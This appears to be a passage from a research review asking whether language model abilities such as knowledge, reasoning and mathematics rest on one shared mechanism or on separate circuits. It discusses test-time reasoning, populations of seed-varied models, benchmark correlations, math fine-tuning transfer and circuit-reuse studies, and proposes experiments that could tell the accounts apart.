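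The decline in arithmetic seems to depend on the amount of data per parameter. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Neither further training with rewards for correct answers nor extra computation during testing removed the difference between knowledge and reasoning. Changing the learning rate and the initial parameter values produced a similar difference, so it is not unique to mixture-of-experts models. It may be a form of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does less well on new problems.

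The line between the two kinds of task is also uncertain. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, as a memorisation task, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a common-sense reasoning task.

These studies are evidence against a single mechanism behind both knowledge and reasoning, but not against a narrower one behind many reasoning tasks. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, performance on both mathematics and common-sense tasks improved more from active parameters than from extra experts. The two kinds of task may share a process that needs a wide network, or they may rely on separate circuits that each need one.

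### Reasoning time

Models can also use extra compute after training by writing out more reasoning before they answer, which often helps with competition mathematics and programming. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested whether it also helps with factual questions when models cannot look anything up. The researchers gave 14 models different amounts of reasoning time on three sets of questions.

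For most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require factual knowledge and several steps, GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 percentage points from low to medium effort but no further at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than 6 points on simple factual questions as their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limits often cut off their reasoning. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly to questions they had declined to answer when they reasoned less.

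Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement using the example of arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from general principles. More computation by the same model cannot add information about the answer that its parameters lack. A question that a model can solve step by step is different, because the question itself may contain the information the model needs.

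Adding parameters improves both factual knowledge and reasoning, while extra reasoning time mainly improves reasoning. The two inputs therefore do not appear to improve both kinds of task in the same proportion. However, this comparison is indirect because Zhao and colleagues did not measure both kinds of task in the same experiment. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier. A defender of a unified mechanism could reply that longer reasoning gives the mechanism more time to work without improving its quality, which depends on training.

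## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Public models differ in size, data, age and tuning, and statistical adjustments can account only for measured differences. In an experiment, researchers decide what varies. They can train many models of the same size and check whether benchmark scores still correlate, give a model extra training in one subject and test it on others, or look inside a model to see whether it uses the same circuits for different tasks.

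### Populations of equal-sized models

In the strictest design, researchers train one model many times and change only the random seed, which sets the starting parameter values and the order of the training text. Scale and data are then identical across runs, so neither can cause scores on two tests to correlate.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides one such population, with Pythia models trained at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten seeds at each size. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, although models of the same size often disagreed on individual questions. On four of the eight tests, no model did better than guessing. Two of the ten largest models were outliers whose training loss had suddenly spiked. A model that trained badly will probably do worse on most tests, so two of those among ten could create a general factor on their own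 in a factor analysis.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each for *Signal and Noise* (2025) and released their scores on 30 benchmarks. Ten of the models differed in their starting values and ten in the order of their training data. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on 13 benchmarks, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the saved copies of the model are not public.

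Other researchers hold size fixed and vary the training text, usually to find out which text produces the best model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes and with three seeds. Only the largest size, 1 billion parameters, has three complete runs for every collection, which gives 75 fully trained models of equal size, with scores on ten multiple-choice tests. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller models, with 30 million parameters, but scores them on 52 tasks. Its default is 75 models for text from 24 topics. Newer families include Delphi, which *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists among those whose models differ only in seed.

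As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of any of these populations.

### A general factor without differences in scale

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports enough scores for a rough calculation. Its 64 models each had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 billion tokens. They differed only in how much of their training text came from each of 17 sources, including web pages, patents, medical papers and program code.

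The next table gives the correlations between the six tests on which scores were well above guessing, across the first 16 models they list. Of these tests, PiQA covers physical common sense, and ARC Easy and SciQ contain science questions. In LAMBADA the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in COPA it must identify a likely cause or effect.

| | HellaSwag | PiQA | LAMBADA | COPA | ARC Easy | SciQ |
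|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| PiQA | 0.94 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| LAMBADA | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| COPA | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| ARC Easy | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.66 |
| SciQ | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1 |

The mean correlation was 0.54, and the first principal component accounted for about 64% of the variance, although the small sample inflates that share. On the other seven tests, average scores were within about five points of chance, and the mean correlation was −0.10.

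Parameters, tokens and compute were the same for all 16 models, so differences in scale cannot have produced these correlations, but the mix of training text probably did. The share of ordinary web pages ranged from 5.5% to 38% and had a correlation of 0.90 with a model's average standardised score on the six tests. Removing its linear effect lowers the mean correlation between tests from 0.54 to about 0.13 and leaves five of the 15 pairs of tests negatively correlated. The strongest remaining positive correlations are between HellaSwag and PiQA, which both test everyday common sense, and between the two science tests.

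These figures are rough because they come from 16 models, but they suggest that the choice of training text can be a common cause, whether through separate circuits or a single process.

Comparing only models of similar size can also reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlate at about +0.5 across 4,576 public models of all sizes. Among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.68. Tuning could be responsible, since Hardy and colleagues estimated that chat templates had opposite effects on their MATH and MuSR factors.

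A regression that removed the effect of size across the whole sample gave a correlation of +0.32 for the same pair. Such a regression estimates one average relationship for models of every size, so it can miss a conflict that appears only in some of them. Training models of equal size avoids this problem.

### How many models a proper test would need

Ten or 20 models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks for AI agents, the correlation between MMLU scores and one safety measure was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 once there were 20. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven models at random from a set of 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation between two benchmarks of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Zhu estimates that more than 100 models are needed to keep the standard error of a correlation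 below about 0.1.

Measurement error makes the problem worse, because models that differ only in seed have similar scores. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation between runs of at most about 2 percentage points. Suppose the true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a test with 1,000 questions and scores around 50%, chance adds an error of about 1.6 points. The test's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences, is then

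1² / (1² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.3.

If two tests have the same reliability, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. The next table gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level.

| Reliability of each test | Observed correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | about 970 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | about 350 |
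| 0.8 | 0.24 | about 130 |
| 1 | 0.30 | about 85 |

In this example, each test would need 10,000 questions to reach a reliability of 0.8. Asking the same questions again would help little if the model always gives its most likely answer, so repeated measurements need new questions. Researchers could estimate each test's reliability by splitting the test in half and correlating the scores on the two halves.

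Scores also fluctuate from one training checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging several late checkpoints reduces this noise. Replacing accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer can also reduce it, and Magnusson and colleagues found this measure more informative for many tests on small models.

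A reasonable design would have 150 to 200 models of one size, at least ten tests on which they do clearly better than guessing, two sets of questions per test and several saved copies of each model. Training that many models is feasible. The largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations each to train, so 200 of that size would take 1.4 × 10²³, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Gemma 2 9B.

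The 75 existing models could provide a preliminary answer. Researchers could average each test's scores over the three models trained on each of the 25 collections of text, then correlate the tests across collections. This would show how strongly the choice of text affects all tests together. They could then subtract each collection's average from its three models' scores, leaving only differences between seeds, and check whether those differences still correlate across tests.

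### Extra training in mathematics

Another approach is to improve a model in one subject and see what else improves. If mathematics relies on its own circuits, making a model better at mathematics should not make it better at programming or reading.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, extra training on mathematics problems only. Two versions learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one with long written reasoning and one without. A third used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right. The researchers tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning and four that needed little reasoning.

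| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without ACPBench | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 35.7 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

(Average percentages, recalculated from the individual tests because some of the printed averages do not match them.)

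All three methods improved other reasoning by 14 points or more, but for the two imitation versions, nearly all of that gain came from ACPBench, a test of planning, where scores rose from 10.7% to almost 70%. The version that gained less than 5 points in mathematics had the highest ACPBench score. The original model had probably failed to give its answers in the required format, and any training on questions with clear final answers may have fixed that.

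Format can also lower scores. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing should give about 50%. The two imitation versions scored 2.3% and 3.3%, far lower than they would if they had only become worse at spotting invented facts.

Reinforcement learning produced more convincing transfer. Excluding ACPBench, reasoning scores rose by almost 10 points, including a rise from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems. Scores on medical examination questions rose by less than 3 points, as one would expect if the training improved reasoning without adding medical facts.

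This could be a transfer of either ability or habit. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's use of a small set of words, notably logical connectives such as "but" and "so". The model may have learned to write out and check its reasoning, and so to use more computation on each question. This habit could help with many tasks even if the circuits for those tasks had not changed.

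The individual numbers are also uncertain. Two of the four mathematics tests come from AIME, a competition with 30 questions per year. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Training adds further variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same fine-tuning with different seeds changed scores about twice as much as one would expect from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

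Several controls would help to separate ability from format and habit:

- Train one copy on easy questions with the same answer format, and subtract its gains.
- Give every model the same limit on written reasoning.
- Measure the probability of the correct answer as well as the accuracy of the written one.
- Repeat each kind of training with several seeds.

Even with these controls, failure to transfer would not rule out a unified mechanism, because the training might have improved only the circuits specific to mathematics. Successful transfer would not prove that a unified mechanism exists, since two subjects can share some components without sharing a process used in every task.

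### Learning brackets before language

Some researchers first train a model on an artificial language, such as sequences of nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. The brackets contain no facts or questions, so any later benefit is unlikely to come from learning how to answer test questions.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tried this with 3-billion-parameter models. Without the brackets, average test scores were between 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. Training first on a bracket language with overlapping nested sequences raised the averages by 1.7 to 1.9 points. The gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA were large for every seed. Scores on a grammar test changed by −0.3 to +0.9 points, although nested brackets might be expected to help most with grammar.

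*Logic Before Language* (2026) uses logical derivations instead of brackets and does more to guard against a transfer of format. After the first stage, the researchers keep the model's middle layers but replace the parts that read and write tokens with untrained ones. They then train the model on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the same data and settings as for a model that skipped the first stage.

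*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a first stage of training on bracket languages, using several human languages and models of 154 to 481 million parameters, and concluded that this stage does not always help.

When gains occur, they have at least two possible explanations. Training on brackets might develop a component that many tasks later use, perhaps for keeping track of distant parts of a text. Or it might only make other skills easier to learn, as in the mutualism model. Copies of the model saved during the second stage could help distinguish these explanations. If skills only support one another's growth, the advantage should build up as the model learns from ordinary text. If researchers could then damage the components trained on brackets without losing the advantage, those components would have helped the model learn the tasks but not perform them afterward.

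### Circuits that different tasks share

Circuit studies look for shared components directly. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. In the first, the model reads a sentence that mentions Matthew and Robert and then describes Robert giving something away, and it has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them.

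The researchers ran the model on pairs of slightly different inputs and swapped the output of one attention head at a time. Attention heads are components that move information from one place in the text to another. If a swap changes the answer, the head matters for the task. Together, the two circuits had 32 important heads, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two.

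Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy. The tasks look different but need similar computations, which probably explains the overlap. Merullo and colleagues contrast these two tasks with a third, completing a date range with a later year. In a smaller GPT-2 model, the circuit for the date task had essentially no heads in common with the circuit for naming the recipient.

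The amount of overlap researchers find depends partly on how they look for it. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even a tiny network trained on simple logical operations can have many valid circuit explanations, although the number of explanations fell as the network learned more operations, up to a maximum of four. If each of two tasks has several valid circuits, the overlap will depend on which circuit researchers choose for each task.

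To count as a unified mechanism, a component shared across tasks must also help determine the right answer, and improving it must raise all the scores. Attention heads that copy a word into the answer may work on many tasks, but other components determine which word they copy. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes a similar difficulty in its experiments. Both of its tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared components might have weighed the evidence in both tasks or only produced the answer.

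Merullo and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of an improvement. They forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours, which made the model less likely to choose those colours and raised its accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. However, they had to know the right answer to every question to choose where the heads should attend. Accuracy on the other task could not rise, because the model already preferred the right name every time. The experiment therefore shows that later parts of the circuit respond to these heads in both tasks, but not that one improvement would raise both scores.

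Researchers can also damage components and watch which tasks fail, but that would pick out the embedding layer too.

### The same circuits at different sizes

We can test whether scale strengthens circuits by following a particular circuit as models grow. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the recipient in a sentence, completing a date range, choosing a pronoun, and making a verb agree with its subject.

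The recipient circuit, which was studied in most detail, used much the same algorithm in models from 160 million parameters upwards, although the attention heads that carried it out could change during training. Larger models also tended to use more components for each task, and model size and circuit size had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9.

This fits the idea that scale adds to many circuits at once, but the tasks were too easy to test it properly. All the models except the weakest ended up performing similarly, so the extra components brought little improvement and would contribute little to a general factor. The same study would be more informative on tasks that small models fail and large ones pass, though Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

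Their results also complicate the claim that the recipient and date tasks share nothing, because both circuits in Pythia use induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Tasks may therefore often share basic operations but rarely share the steps that make them difficult.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence that learning more tasks makes networks represent information more similarly. The effect appeared in small networks, even when no two had learned the same tasks. But two circuits can use the same information to do unrelated things.

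A more direct experiment would use circuit studies to measure how well a shared component works in each of many equal-sized models, then check whether that measure predicts scores on all the benchmarks that depend on the component. Researchers would also have to improve the component in some models, because better training could produce the same correlation by strengthening everything.

### What each account predicts

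If the large experiment with different seeds finds no correlation between test scores, even after correcting for measurement error, the result would be ambiguous. The models might use separate circuits for the tests or one mechanism that works about equally well in every model.

The second possibility is realistic because models that differ only in seed can develop in very similar ways. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that one type of attention head began to form around the thousandth training step in every seed of the smallest Pythia model. To resolve the ambiguity, researchers would have to make the supposed mechanism better in some models than in others. They could, for example, start a randomly chosen half of the models on bracket training, then see whether scores rise on all the tests or only on some.

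The next table assumes reliable tests and controls for answer format and reasoning habits.

| Account | Correlations among models that differ only in seed | Effect of extra training in mathematics | Circuits for different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale strengthens separate circuits | Near zero, or slightly negative if tasks compete for a fixed budget | Gains in mathematics only | Little sharing of the parts that determine the answers |
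| Unified mechanism | Positive for every pair if its quality varies, near zero if it does not | Gains on every test if the training improves the mechanism | One process works on every test, and improving it raises every score |
| Overlapping components | Positive, and highest for tests that share the most | Gains on tests that use the trained components | Different pairs of tasks share different parts |
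| Shared bottleneck | Positive in models that often fail at the bottleneck, weak in models that rarely do | Gains on tests that the bottleneck limits, if the training widens it | A few shared parts, and improving them helps weak models most |
| Skills that support each other | Positive, after starting near zero early in training | Gains elsewhere mainly after further training on other material | Finished circuits need not share any parts |
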